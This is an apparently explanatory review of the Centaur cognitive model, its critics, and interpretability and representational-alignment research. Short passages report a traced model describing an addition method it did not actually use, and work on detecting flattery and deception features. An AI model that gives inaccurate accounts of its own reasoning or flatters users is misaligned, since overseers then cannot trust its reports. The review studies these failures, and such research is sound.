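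The response-time result adds less than it seems to. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) note in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that the uncertainty figure is calculated entirely from the choice probabilities. A model that predicts choices well will therefore also predict response times well wherever Hick's law holds. The result does not measure how long any step in Centaur takes.

The researchers also tried to predict activity in each brain region from Centaur's internal activity, using scans of 94 people playing the two-step task. Centaur's internal activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did. On scans of five people reading short sentences, the advantage was tiny (a difference in correlation of 0.007, p = 0.045). Training on choices alone thus made the model's internal activity somewhat better at predicting human brain activity, at least during a task of the kind Centaur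 had trained on. But such a correlation can arise because the model and the brain both keep track of the same events in the game, even if they use that information differently.

### What the authors claim

Binz and colleagues write that Centaur can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". They say the next step is to "translate this domain-general computational model into a unified theory of human cognition". They acknowledge that Psych-101 leans heavily towards learning and decision-making, and towards participants from Western, educated and rich societies.

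According to *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025), the 2024 preprint called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition, but the published version toned this down. Binz was also modest about the aim in BBC Science Focus's *This 'digital brain' could soon simulate ethically forbidden experiments*, saying that such models might eventually teach researchers something about how people think.

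### Predicting choices without the instructions

A participant needs the instructions to know what to do. Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested whether Centaur does in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), using the four tasks on which it fit people best. They made three changes to the text:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the description of what happened on each trial.
- They deleted everything except the participant's choices.
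- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, whatever came before or after.

Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced with false ones. It beat them on two tasks when it was given only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues, such as how often people repeat their last choice or switch.

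The test with only the choices supports this well, because a model can't be reasoning about a task that the text no longer describes. The instruction to output J is harder to interpret. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what a participant did next, and the rest of the text still showed a participant who often chose something other than J. A good predictor should expect that person to keep doing so. The result therefore shows that the training produced something quite different from an assistant that follows instructions, but it does not show that Centaur misread the instruction.

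Centaur also did best with the original text in every comparison, so it uses the instructions and context to some extent. The Live Science article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study. Burr thinks four tasks are too few to refute the wider research programme but enough to "shift the burden of proof". Centaur's developers had not responded to Live Science's questions about the new findings when the article came out.

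### What happens when Centaur makes the choices itself?

In the tests of fit, Centaur predicts one choice at a time and is then given the person's actual choice, so a wrong prediction never affects the next one. This can make a poor model look good. Suppose someone plays 100 rounds with two slot machines and switches once, halfway through, when the better machine turns bad. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But a simulated player following this rule would stay with the first machine even after it turned bad.

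Binz and colleagues knew about this problem and called free play "a much stronger test". They had Centaur play three games using its own earlier choices. In the horizon task, another game with two slot machines, it earned about as much as people did (an average of 54.1 points against 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. In the two-step task, some people mostly repeat whatever was rewarded last time, while others consider which planet each ship usually reaches. Centaur reproduced this range, with runs of both kinds and mixtures of the two.

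Namazova and colleagues got worse results when they ran Centaur on a game with two machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%. The payout rates swap after 50 rounds, and people and animals usually notice within several rounds. Centaur adjusted only weakly on average, and in some runs it kept choosing the machine that had originally been better until the end. Llama predicted choices less well than Centaur but adjusted better when it played freely. But the comparison data for this game came from a standard learning model, so the test did not compare Centaur with people directly.

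The two groups disagree about the horizon task, which gives players either one free choice or six. People explore more when they have six, because they have time to use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues report that Centaur did not explore more with six choices, and that its choices did not improve over the six rounds as people's did. Different measures could explain part of the disagreement, since a player can earn a typical total without showing the typical pattern from round to round. But that would not explain why Binz and colleagues found human levels of exploration, and the conflict remains unresolved.

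Namazova and colleagues also tried the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. Players must work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and then notice when the rule changes. Centaur made far more errors than people, both by sticking to old rules and by dropping correct ones. A specialised model did better than Centaur at predicting people's choices and at playing the game. This matters for predicting how a model will behave in use, because a deployed model acts on its own earlier outputs, with no human choices to correct it.

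### Limits that people have and Centaur lacks

People can repeat back about seven digits after hearing them once. According to Science's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall as many as 256 digits and would give reaction times of 1 millisecond. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, they argue that nothing in the model's design imposes even the most basic human limits, so simple changes to an experiment can produce wildly implausible behaviour. They also say Binz and colleagues did not check whether Centaur shows the particular effects that decide between psychological theories.

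The digit test shows most clearly that a model can fit human data well while using a different mechanism. The exact memory that Oh and Linzen say makes large models fit reading times poorly also lets Centaur look back at every digit. Training on typical experiments does little to prevent this on lists far longer than a person could remember.

Orr and colleagues base the objection on what a theory rules out. ACT-R, a long-established computer model of the mind, cannot produce memories that become easier to recall as time passes, or better recall for longer lists, so it would be wrong if people behaved that way. Orr and colleagues think Centaur could learn to reproduce data showing these patterns as readily as it reproduces real data, so its success with real data reveals little about why people behave as they do.

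Orr and colleagues also dispute the claim in the preprint, *Centaur* (2024), that the model meets most of the psychologist Allen Newell's criteria for a theory of the mind. One criterion is that a model must operate in real time. The preprint reported that simulating a session of the two-step task took around 30 minutes, compared with 20 for a person. Orr and colleagues reply that the 30 minutes depend on the hardware, and that the model does not specify how long any mental step should take. Another criterion is learning from the environment. Centaur's weights do not change after training, although its predictions shift as the text of a session grows.

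Another objection is that Centaur and the human participants were given different versions of the experiments. In a go/no-go task, people have to press a key quickly for some signals and hold back for others. Centaur reads a written account of the task, and nobody has given human participants that written version. Part of the difficulty for people is stopping a movement they have already begun, which a text can't reproduce.

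### The Minimal Cognitive Grid

Da Pelo and colleagues tried to measure the gap between behaviour and mechanism with a framework called LAPITHS. Its Minimal Cognitive Grid scores a model from 0 to 1 on three things: whether its structure follows an accepted theory of how people do the task (half of the total score), how many kinds of ability it covers, and how well its performance matches that of people.

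For the two-step task, they derived four structural requirements from theories of human learning. A model should update its estimates after each reward (weight 1/3), calculate which planet each ship is likely to reach and what it would find there (1/3), hold information between the first choice and the outcome (1/6), and have a limited memory (1/6). They judged that Centaur meets only the third. Its overall score was

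0.5 × 0.17 (structure) + 0.25 × 0.37 (generality) + 0.25 × 0.96 (performance) = 0.42

Changing the weights by 30% in either direction moved the total between 0.32 and 0.51 but left the structure score low.

The grid makes the critics' standard explicit, but Centaur's low score partly follows from their assumptions. Because Centaur's design has no explicit part for calculating where the ships will go, Da Pelo and colleagues decided that it does not calculate this. They did not look for such a calculation in its internal activity, where training could have produced one. The performance score is also odd because it treats the fit of a specialised cognitive model as the human baseline and deducts points for any difference, so Centaur lost points for predicting people better than that model did.

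The second part of LAPITHS tests whether other systems can match Centaur's fit without training on Psych-101. Da Pelo and colleagues let five general-purpose models, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, consult a file about the two-step task. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, compared with 0.51 for Centaur, though the difference between Centaur and Llama 4 Maverick was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that a human-like fit does not require human-like structure.

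The researchers' own control experiment weakens this comparison. For each trial, the file listed which choices would bring treasure, which players can't know before they choose. When the researchers removed that information, Llama 4 Maverick's score worsened to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, close to the 0.693 of random guessing. So the models came near Centaur's score with the help of information that Centaur did not have. The result still shows that a model can fit people's choices fairly well for reasons unrelated to how people learn the game, but it does not show that Centaur's fit is easy to reproduce with the same information.

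The brain comparison has a similar problem, and Da Pelo and colleagues warn that its figures are not comparable. Three of their models produced made-up activity levels for 14 brain regions, which correlated with real scans at 0.86 to 0.93, while Centaur's highest correlation was about 0.37. But their models had seen an example of a typical scan, so they could score well by repeating which regions are usually more active than others. Centaur's figure measures how well its internal activity predicts the rise and fall within each region over the game, which is a harder task.

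### Getting explanations out of a predictor

Centaur can help researchers explain behaviour even if it is not itself an explanation. Binz and colleagues show this with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, who varied in reliability, approved of each. They prompted DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length, to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more approvals and use the most reliable expert only to break ties.

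The researchers turned this rule into a small model and compared it with Centaur using the Akaike information criterion, which penalises both poor fit and extra parameters. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5, where lower is better. In all the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, people had chosen the product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert favoured it. The researchers then revised the small model to assume that people weigh the number of approvals and the experts' reliability together, and it scored 71.7.

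Here the researchers used Centaur to estimate how predictable people are. The estimate showed that their rule had missed something and where to look for it. The explanation is in the small model, which anyone can read. Binz and colleagues have since built other interpretable models by repeating this kind of refinement, according to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026).

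Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, look for explanations inside the models. They break a model's internal activity into simpler features, group features that respond to the same kinds of text, and label each group with a function. For example, one of the 270 groups responds when one statement contradicts another. The labels helped predict which new texts would activate a group, and changing a group's activity tended to change the output in line with its label. Sun and colleagues also found distinct patterns behind failures such as invented facts and flattery of the user, and used these patterns to detect and reduce the failures.

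Sun and colleagues then used these internal patterns to improve classical models of human decision-making, much as Binz and colleagues used Centaur's predictions, and the revised models fit new human data better. This is more informative than fit alone because the interventions show that the groups affect what the model does. The interventions do not show that people have matching parts, and Sun and colleagues say they are not implying biological equivalence. Most of the tests also used Gemma2-2B, which is very small by current standards.

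Shah and colleagues argue that researchers should take four steps before treating a model like Centaur as an explanation. They should adapt the human task so that the model faces an equivalent one, state how the model's outputs correspond to human measurements, check the fit on the conditions that separate rival theories, and finally compare rival models. Shah and colleagues count Centaur's breadth in its favour because a model is less likely to match human results by chance across many experiments than in one.

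By these standards, Centaur is strongest on breadth and on the comparison with Llama, which isolates the effect of training on human choices. It is weaker on equivalent tasks, because people never did the written versions, and on decisive conditions. For example, the horizon task tests whether people explore more when they have longer to benefit. Centaur fit people's choices in that task well on average, but Namazova and colleagues could not find the effect when Centaur played the task itself.

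### From predicting choices to behaving safely

Centaur is good evidence that one model can predict people's choices across many experiments like those in Psych-101, including some it was not trained on. This is useful to psychologists planning studies. But its predictive success gives little reason to think that it works the way people do when they choose, since it can predict choices without the task instructions, lacks human memory limits and may diverge from human behaviour when it generates choices on its own.

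None of these experiments measured whether Centaur is safe. Centaur predicted people's answers in a study of moral decisions, but a model can predict people's choices without choosing well itself, and an accurate model of people will also reproduce their bad choices. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur kept Llama's performance on standard machine-learning tests and moved closer to people on a set of ten behavioural measures. Neither result concerns deception, evasion of controls or the harm done by mistakes.

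Centaur and Llama would nevertheless make a good pair for a safety test, because Centaur is Llama with a small set of added weights trained on human choices. Researchers could give both models the same practical tasks, let them act freely, and compare how often and how badly each fails. Neither Binz and colleagues nor the critics discussed here have run this test.

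## What does study of model internals show about human-like behaviour?

Most of Centaur's critics judged it by its outputs or its design. Researchers can also study the activity inside a network as it turns text into a prediction, which gives two kinds of evidence. Correlational evidence shows that internal activity rises and falls with another measure, such as the time people spend on a word. Causal evidence comes from changing the internal activity and checking whether the output changes. Suppose part of a network is active whenever a plural noun appears. The network might not use that part. But if switching it off makes the model write "was" where it had written "were", that part affects the choice of verb.

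### Reading a prediction from the middle of a network

A transformer is a stack of layers. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, which every layer revises. After the last layer, a final table of weights turns the list into a score for each possible next token, and the scores become probabilities. A technique called the logit lens applies that final table early. It might take the list as it stands after layer 10 of 48, skip the other 38 layers, and convert it directly:

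probabilities at layer l = softmax(W × norm(hₗ))

Here hₗ is the list after layer l, norm rescales it, W is the final table, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Middle layers may not store information in the form the final table requires, so a variant called the tuned lens corrects the list first. Researchers train the correction on ordinary text to match the model's final predictions, without any human reading data.

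Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, used both lenses to revisit the finding that larger models fit reading times worse. They calculated surprisal at the layers of 21 models, the largest with 66 billion weights, and compared it with 15 sets of human data. Besides self-paced reading, these covered three other measures:

- Gaze duration is how long the eyes rest on a word before first moving off it.
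- In the Maze task, readers choose at each step which of two words continues the sentence, and the researchers time the choice.
- The N400 is an electrical signal from the brain that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears.

The final layer usually did not fit the human data best. Larger models often fit worse than smaller ones when judged by their final layers, as earlier studies had found, but generally fit as well or better when judged by their best layers. One exception was the Maze task on a set of stories, where larger models still did worse. Kuribayashi and colleagues conclude that large models have smaller, more human-like ones "nested" inside them.

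The table gives some of the logit-lens results, as the average ΔLL multiplied by 1,000 for each fifth of the network. Higher scores are better, but they can be compared only within a row.

| Human measure and text | First fifth of layers | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze duration, newspaper editorials | 16.5 | 17.8 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
| Self-paced reading, stories | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
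| Maze task, the same stories | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |
| Self-paced reading, sentences from an experiment | 7.4 | 12.1 | 15.3 | 15.8 | 15.8 |

Early layers tended to fit gaze durations and self-paced reading times, while later layers fit the slower Maze and N400 measures. The two rows for the stories show this most clearly because both use the same text. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that early layers correspond to quick recognition of a word and later ones to working out its meaning in context.

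The last row does not fit this account, since self-paced reading of those sentences matched the later layers better. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) describes a follow-up study that may explain why. There, early layers fit ordinary reading better, while later layers better fit the difficulty of grammatically tricky sentences. The best layer therefore depends on the sentence as well as on the speed of the human response. The pattern was also not clear for less common measures, such as the time people spend on a word when they return to it.

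Early layers may fit reading times because they use less context. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that predictions from early layers resemble those of a simple model that uses only the previous word. The inner layers also improved the fit most on long, rare words, where Oh and Linzen think large models have memorized too much. That supports Oh and Linzen's account, but it equally supports the simpler one, in which reading times follow statistics about short runs of words. If the simpler account is right, an early layer fits human reading because it contains rough information about which words follow which, and calling it a human-like reader would overstate the similarity.

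All of this evidence is correlational, because nobody changed the early layers to see what would happen. The early "predictions" exist only because researchers applied the final table at earlier layers than the model does.

### Does choosing the best layer afterwards weaken the result?

A network with 48 layers has 48 chances to fit the human data well, while the smallest GPT-2 has 12. Even if every layer were equally good, the best of 48 would tend to beat the best of 12 by luck. Larger models usually have more layers, so this could make them look more human-like than they are. Another problem, as *The Depth of a Prediction* points out, is that Kuribayashi and colleagues picked the best layer and measured its fit on the same data.

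Luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, because neighbouring layers make similar predictions and many of them did well. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that typically around 80% of inner layers beat the best final-layer score in the same family of models. The share varied, though, and for gaze durations on the newspaper editorials it was 80% in the largest GPT-2 but zero in a Pythia model with a billion weights.

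The claim that inner layers often fit better than the final one therefore holds up fairly well. The claim that larger models fit better is weaker, since it depends directly on comparing each model's best-fitting layer. It also held up less well outside English. In tests covering 13 languages, the final layer was still rarely the best, but larger models continued to fit worse in several.

A fairer comparison would choose the layer on one part of the data and score it on another. *The Depth of a Prediction* does this in order to set a demanding baseline for a new measure, resolution depth, which locates where in the network the surprisal of a word changes:

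D = Σ vᵢ|sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ|sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|

Here sᵢ is the word's surprisal after layer i, and vᵢ is how far through the network that step lies, from 0 to 1. In a four-layer network, two words might both start at 10 bits and end at 2. The first falls to 4 bits after one layer, then to 2, and stays there, so D is about 0.19. The second stays at 10 bits for two layers, falls to 8 after the third, and reaches 2 after the fourth, so D is about 0.81. Both words have the same final surprisal, but people should spend longer on the second if resolution depth matters.

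Across ten models and eight collections of English reading data, people read these late-settling words more slowly. Adding resolution depth improved predictions of reading time on held-back text about a third as much as adding entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next word. However, the gain for GPT-2 models depended on one collection and the gain for Pythia models on another. When the analysis treated the eight collections as a sample of possible texts, the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.37). The order of the layers seemed to matter, since the real order gave better predictions than a scrambled one in seven of the eight collections.

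*Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) examines the path of GPT-2's internal activity from word to word rather than from layer to layer. It compares this path with the reading times of over 2,000 people on garden-path sentences and 181 people on stories. According to *The Depth of a Prediction*, sharp turns in the path help predict reading times beyond what surprisal alone can predict. This is also a correlation, but it is another sign that a model's final probabilities leave out information relevant to human reading.

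### Attention and working memory

Some researchers see a resemblance in the way transformers look back at earlier words. A leading theory of human sentence processing, cue-based retrieval, holds that a verb prompts readers to search their memory for its subject. The search gets harder when several words match the description. Consider two sentences:

- The resident who was living near the dangerous warehouse was complaining.
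- The resident who said that the warehouse was dangerous was complaining.

A reader who reaches "was complaining" needs to retrieve its subject, "the resident". In the second sentence, "the warehouse" is also the subject of a verb, so it competes with "the resident". *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (2025) cites a 2002 experiment in which people read the verb more slowly when there was such a competitor.

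Attention in a transformer works in a similar way. The current token produces a list of numbers called a query, each earlier token has a list called a key, and the closer the match, the more the current token draws on the earlier one. Ryu and Lewis (2022), in *Using Transformer Language Models to Integrate Surprisal, Entropy, and Working Memory Retrieval*, treat this as an implementation of cue-based retrieval. They measure how widely attention is spread:

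attention entropy = −Σ aᵢ log₂ aᵢ

where aᵢ is the share of attention that goes to earlier token i. The entropy is 0 bits if all the attention goes to "resident" and 1 bit if it divides equally between "resident" and "warehouse". Ryu and Lewis found that attention entropy follows the theory's predictions about interference. It also predicts reading times independently of surprisal. Futrell and Mahowald had later work by the same pair in mind when they mentioned parallels between transformers and working memory.

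Lewis has continued this research at the University of Michigan. Sutton reports in *What AI is teaching us about the human mind* that the models' retrieval patterns predict how long people's eyes stay on particular words, although nobody trained the models to do that. Lewis's colleague Chandra Sripada studies a different parallel. In the Stroop task, people see the word "red" in blue ink and have to name the ink colour, but their habit of reading the word gets in the way. Sripada finds a similar division in language models between automatic responses and slower ones that draw on the prompt. Sripada plans to scan people's brains during such tasks and compare the patterns with those in models.

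The main difficulty with the memory parallel is that a transformer looks back in many ways at once. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, each with its own pattern of attention. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) objects that if each head performs a retrieval, the model performs 144 at every word. Ryu and Lewis focused on a few heads whose patterns matched grammatical relations such as subject and verb. That is reasonable if the model uses those heads to track these relations, but it raises the same worry as choosing the best layer. A better test would be to switch those heads off and check whether the model loses track of the subject.

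*Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* intervened on memory by building the transformers with fading memory mentioned earlier. The change made them better at learning language, including grammar, but worse at fitting reading times. These results are causal evidence about the effect of memory on a model. They also suggest that giving a model one human limitation does not necessarily make its behaviour more human.

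### Two readings of one sentence

The most direct internal evidence about garden paths comes from Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*. They gave models unfinished sentences such as "After the politician signed the bill". A comma should come next if the politician signed the bill. If "the bill" starts a new clause, the next word might be "was", as in "After the politician signed the bill was law". They measured the model's preference as the difference between the two probabilities:

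m = P(comma) − P("was")

To find out what drives the preference, Hanna and Mueller needed parts of the network that they could label. Single neurons are often unsuitable because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. They instead used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at a time. They then estimated how much m would change if they set each feature to zero. To do this, they multiplied the feature's activity by the slope of m with respect to that activity, averaging the slope over several levels of activity to make the estimate more accurate.

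In Pythia-70m, a very small model with 70 million weights, 65 features had a sizeable effect on sentences of this type. Most of those in the early layers responded to a single word. One responded to "the" and shifted the model's preference, even though "the" gives no clue to the right reading. Later layers had features that responded to categories a linguist would recognise, such as subjects, objects of verbs, and words that could end a subordinate clause.

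Hanna and Mueller then changed these features while the model ran, turning the subject features up and the object features off at "bill", and moving the end of the clause back to "signed". This reversed the model's preference, making it favour "was". Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had no effect. With sentences such as "The guitarist knew the song", where the model leaned towards "was" from the start, the opposite changes made it prefer to end the sentence after "song". These interventions show that the features influence the prediction.

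The features also show that the model keeps more than one reading open. On ambiguous sentences, more than half of the features for each reading were active at the same time. A separate program trained to recover grammatical relations from the model's activity also gave both readings some probability. This supports the suggestion that models underestimate how much readers slow down when a garden-path sentence becomes unambiguous because the models keep several readings open, though some psychologists think people also keep several open.

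### Does the model revise its reading?

Theories differ on whether readers who discover that they have misread a sentence repair the structure they have already built or analyse the sentence again. Either way, the first reading can linger, as it did for the people who said that the man hunted the deer.

Hanna and Mueller tested this with Gemma-2-2b, a larger model that could answer such questions. It answered 71% of questions correctly for garden paths of this type and 83% for the guitarist type, compared with 50% for guessing. If the model repaired its first reading, its answers should depend on the grammatical features it used while reading. The features behind its answers hardly overlapped with those (0% for one type of sentence and 0.2% for the other), and changing the earlier features barely affected accuracy.

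Reanalysis would produce a new set of grammatical features, but the researchers did not find that either. The most influential features pushed the model towards "yes" or "no" regardless of grammar, and some were usually active on phrases such as "Of course". The model apparently reached its answers in a way that fits neither theory of what people do. From the answers alone, a psychologist might reasonably have concluded that Gemma had revised its reading with some difficulty, as a person would.

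The study covers only two small models. Its tests trace what drives a yes-or-no answer, so they would have missed a revision that did not affect the answer. The account of Pythia's preferences is also incomplete. On a measure where 1 means that the selected features reproduce the whole model's behaviour, they scored 0.20 for one type of sentence and 3.48 for the other. Hanna and Mueller can show that particular features matter, but not how all the relevant parts of the model work together.

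### How a model added 36 and 59

The same gap between behaviour and process is easier to see in arithmetic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic researchers on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2025, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, added 36 and 59.

The model worked along parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the answer, about 92. Another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these determine the answer, because 95 is the only number near 92 that ends in 5. Zhong and colleagues' small networks, which added numbers around a circle, also combined several partial results.

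When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it said that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The tracing showed that the model had not used this method, which is correct, taught in school, and explained in many texts written by people. The model had learned to add separately from learning how people explain addition.

The evidence for the parallel paths is partly causal. Circuit tracing builds a simplified copy of the network, uses it to draw a diagram of which features influence which, and then checks parts of the diagram by changing features in the real model. The diagram can still leave things out, and it describes one model on one kind of problem.

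The difference affects which mistakes to expect. A pupil who forgets to carry will say that 36 plus 59 is 85, and a model whose rough estimate is ten too low could also produce 85. But the model's estimate could be off by ten on any sum, including 32 plus 54, where the pupil can't make that mistake because there is nothing to carry. A teacher who believed the model's explanation would check only the sums that involve carrying and would miss some of its errors.

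People also give wrong accounts of how they reached an answer, so a model's mistaken explanation can still be human-like. But a human-sounding explanation is weak evidence that the model reached its answer as a person would. Futrell and Mahowald make a related point about grammar, that a model may use a different system to answer questions about language than to produce ordinary text. Hanna and Mueller's results on follow-up questions are consistent with this. A model that writes out its working before it answers is a somewhat different case, because the written steps become part of its input and can affect the result.

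### Using psychology without assuming a likeness

These cases suggest two ways of using cognitive science to study language models. One is to assume that a model is like a person and predict its behaviour from what psychologists know about people, as the teacher does who checks only for carrying errors. The other is to borrow the experiments and mathematical tools that psychologists developed to study minds they couldn't observe directly. Hanna and Mueller used garden-path sentences because these separate two readings, which they would have done even if the model had turned out to be nothing like a human reader. Hanna and Mueller advise researchers to be "cautious in (but not entirely averse to)" describing models in terms of human thought.

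Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, borrow a model of politeness. It describes how a speaker chooses what to say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. The value of each possible remark is a weighted sum:

U = ω_inf × U_inf + ω_soc × U_soc + ω_pre × U_pre

U_inf is high if the remark gives the listener accurate information, and U_soc is high if it makes the listener feel good. U_pre is high if the remark makes the speaker seem to strike the right balance between honesty and kindness. The three ω values are the weights the speaker gives these goals, and the speaker is more likely to make remarks with higher U.

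Suppose the cake deserves one star, and ignore U_pre. "It was terrible" makes the listener certain that the cake deserved one star, so U_inf is 0 (the logarithm of 1) and U_soc is 1, the number of stars the listener infers. "It wasn't amazing" leaves the listener only 37% sure that the cake deserved one star, so U_inf is about −1, but the listener expects two stars on average, so U_soc is 2. A speaker with weights of 0.7 for information and 0.3 for kindness values the first remark at 0.3 and the second at −0.1, and so tends to be blunt. If the weights are reversed, the values are 0.7 and 1.1, and the speaker tends to be polite.

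Murthy and colleagues gave language models scenarios like this, each with a true rating from one to five stars and eight possible remarks. They then worked out which weights best explained the models' choices. They also asked the models which remarks were true of which ratings, so that the calculation used each model's understanding of "terrible" instead of a person's.

Models that reasoned before answering gave more weight to information and less to kindness. Telling a model to be informative or kind shifted these priorities in the expected direction, but more strongly than the same instruction shifted people's. In a second set of experiments, the researchers followed two open models through post-training and found that the priorities changed most in the first quarter. The choice of starting model appeared to matter more than the feedback data or the training method. This is useful for a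 developer trying to find out why a model tends to flatter users.

The study's evidence about internals is indirect. Varying the instructions shows what causes the models' choices to change, but Murthy and colleagues did not look for parts of the network that correspond to the three weights. They partly justify their approach by saying that the models learned from human behaviour. The method doesn't strictly need this, because the equation can describe any system that chooses among remarks if it predicts that system's choices well. On held-out data, the fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for weights drawn at random. Random weights are a weak baseline, and a simpler rule with no theory of politeness might also have beaten them.

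### How complete can an account of the internals be?

If interpretability researchers could explain a whole network, nobody would need to guess how it works from its resemblance to people. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years pursuing that goal by breaking networks into parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that the team had shifted its priorities over the past year towards work likely to help safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

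Lindsey also explains that studying model internals has become more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. What a model writes about its own work, already misleading in the case of 36 plus 59, may therefore tell people less in future. Researchers can still use the partial methods to look for features linked to deception, or to the persona a model has adopted, without explaining everything else in the model.

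In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field gave up too early on studying neurons directly. A neuron in an older image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and such examples persuaded many researchers that networks pack unrelated ideas together. Cammarata blames ordinary faults in that network's design and says that, with later improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and extends it to most neurons in language models with up to trillions of weights. If it is right, researchers could understand those neurons whether or not the human brain contains anything like them.

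## Does making a model more human-like make it more reliable?

Models that closely resemble people also differ from other models in size, design and training, so comparing finished models cannot show whether the resemblance makes them more reliable. A stronger test is to make a model more human-like and see whether it handles unfamiliar material, misleading inputs and ambiguous cases better. Most such experiments use computer vision models, so they provide only indirect evidence about language models.

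### Finding the odd one out

These experiments usually concern representational alignment, the degree to which a model and people treat the same things as similar. To measure it, researchers often show people three pictures and ask which is the odd one out. Someone who sees a lizard, a dog and a leaf will probably pick the leaf, which implies that they see the lizard and the dog as the most similar pair.

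Researchers work out a vision model's choice from its internal activity. The model turns each picture into a list of numbers. Multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding up the results gives the similarity S of the two pictures. The three similarities then give probabilities:

P(i and j are the closest pair) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)]

Suppose S is 3 for the lizard and the leaf, 2 for the lizard and the dog, and 0 for the dog and the leaf. The lizard and the leaf then have a 71% probability of being the closest pair, which would make the dog the odd one out. The lizard and the dog, the pair most people would choose, have only a 26% probability. The model may still label all three pictures correctly, so an accuracy test would not reveal that its judgment of similarity differs from most people's.

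### Training vision models on human judgements

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) reports that a standard image classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. The researchers tried to correct such faults in several vision models, starting from 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people had made about pictures of 1,854 objects.

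Human judgements are expensive to collect, so the researchers used the ones they had to generate artificial ones. They took SigLIP, a model trained on captioned images, and adjusted its representations to make its choices more like people's. The adjustment also accounted for how much people were likely to disagree about each set of pictures. SigLIP's agreement with human choices rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and disagreement among people limits any model to about 66.7%. The researchers used the adjusted SigLIP to judge ten million sets of three photographs, and trained other models to match its probabilities while staying close to their original weights.

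The training made the models more human-like. On new sets of pictures from widely different categories, they agreed with the majority of people 66% to 69% of the time, up from 35% to 57% before training.

The models also became more reliable on most tests. Training improved accuracy in 32 of 40 cases when each model had a single labelled example of every category in a new collection. They also got better at recognising unfamiliar members of a category, such as poodles after learning "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that models tend to misclassify, every model improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

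The longer preprint by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), which has the same title, reports smaller gains elsewhere, averaging 1.8 points on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted pictures and 1.4 points on sketches, sculptures and the like. SigLIP models got slightly worse on both. Other choices in training mattered more than the human judgements. Even after training on those judgements, a standard classifier got only 15.2% of the ImageNet-A photographs right, while another model, which learned from captioned images without this training, got 50%.

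The preprint also describes a control in which models learned from SigLIP before it was adjusted to match people. On the original odd-one-out test, this raised a standard classifier's agreement with people from 34.9% to 47.5%, and the full method raised it to 60.5%. So about half the gain in human-likeness came from copying SigLIP. The gains in reliability need the same comparison, because copying a strong model could help for reasons unrelated to matching people.

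To assess uncertainty, the researchers compared how evenly each model spread its probabilities with how long people took to choose. On the widely different categories, the correlation rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51. The models had become less certain about the sets that people found hard. But users need a model to be less certain when it is wrong. A model could match people's uncertainty about lizards and leaves and still be overconfident about a shadow on an X-ray.

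### Matching a monkey's visual cortex

Human-like vision might also make a model harder to fool. An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a model misclassify it. In *Aligning model and macaque inferior temporal cortex representations...*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues trained networks to represent images more like the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. They report that the networks then behaved more like people and resisted adversarial examples better. This is some of the more direct evidence that human-likeness helps, because the researchers changed the representations themselves.

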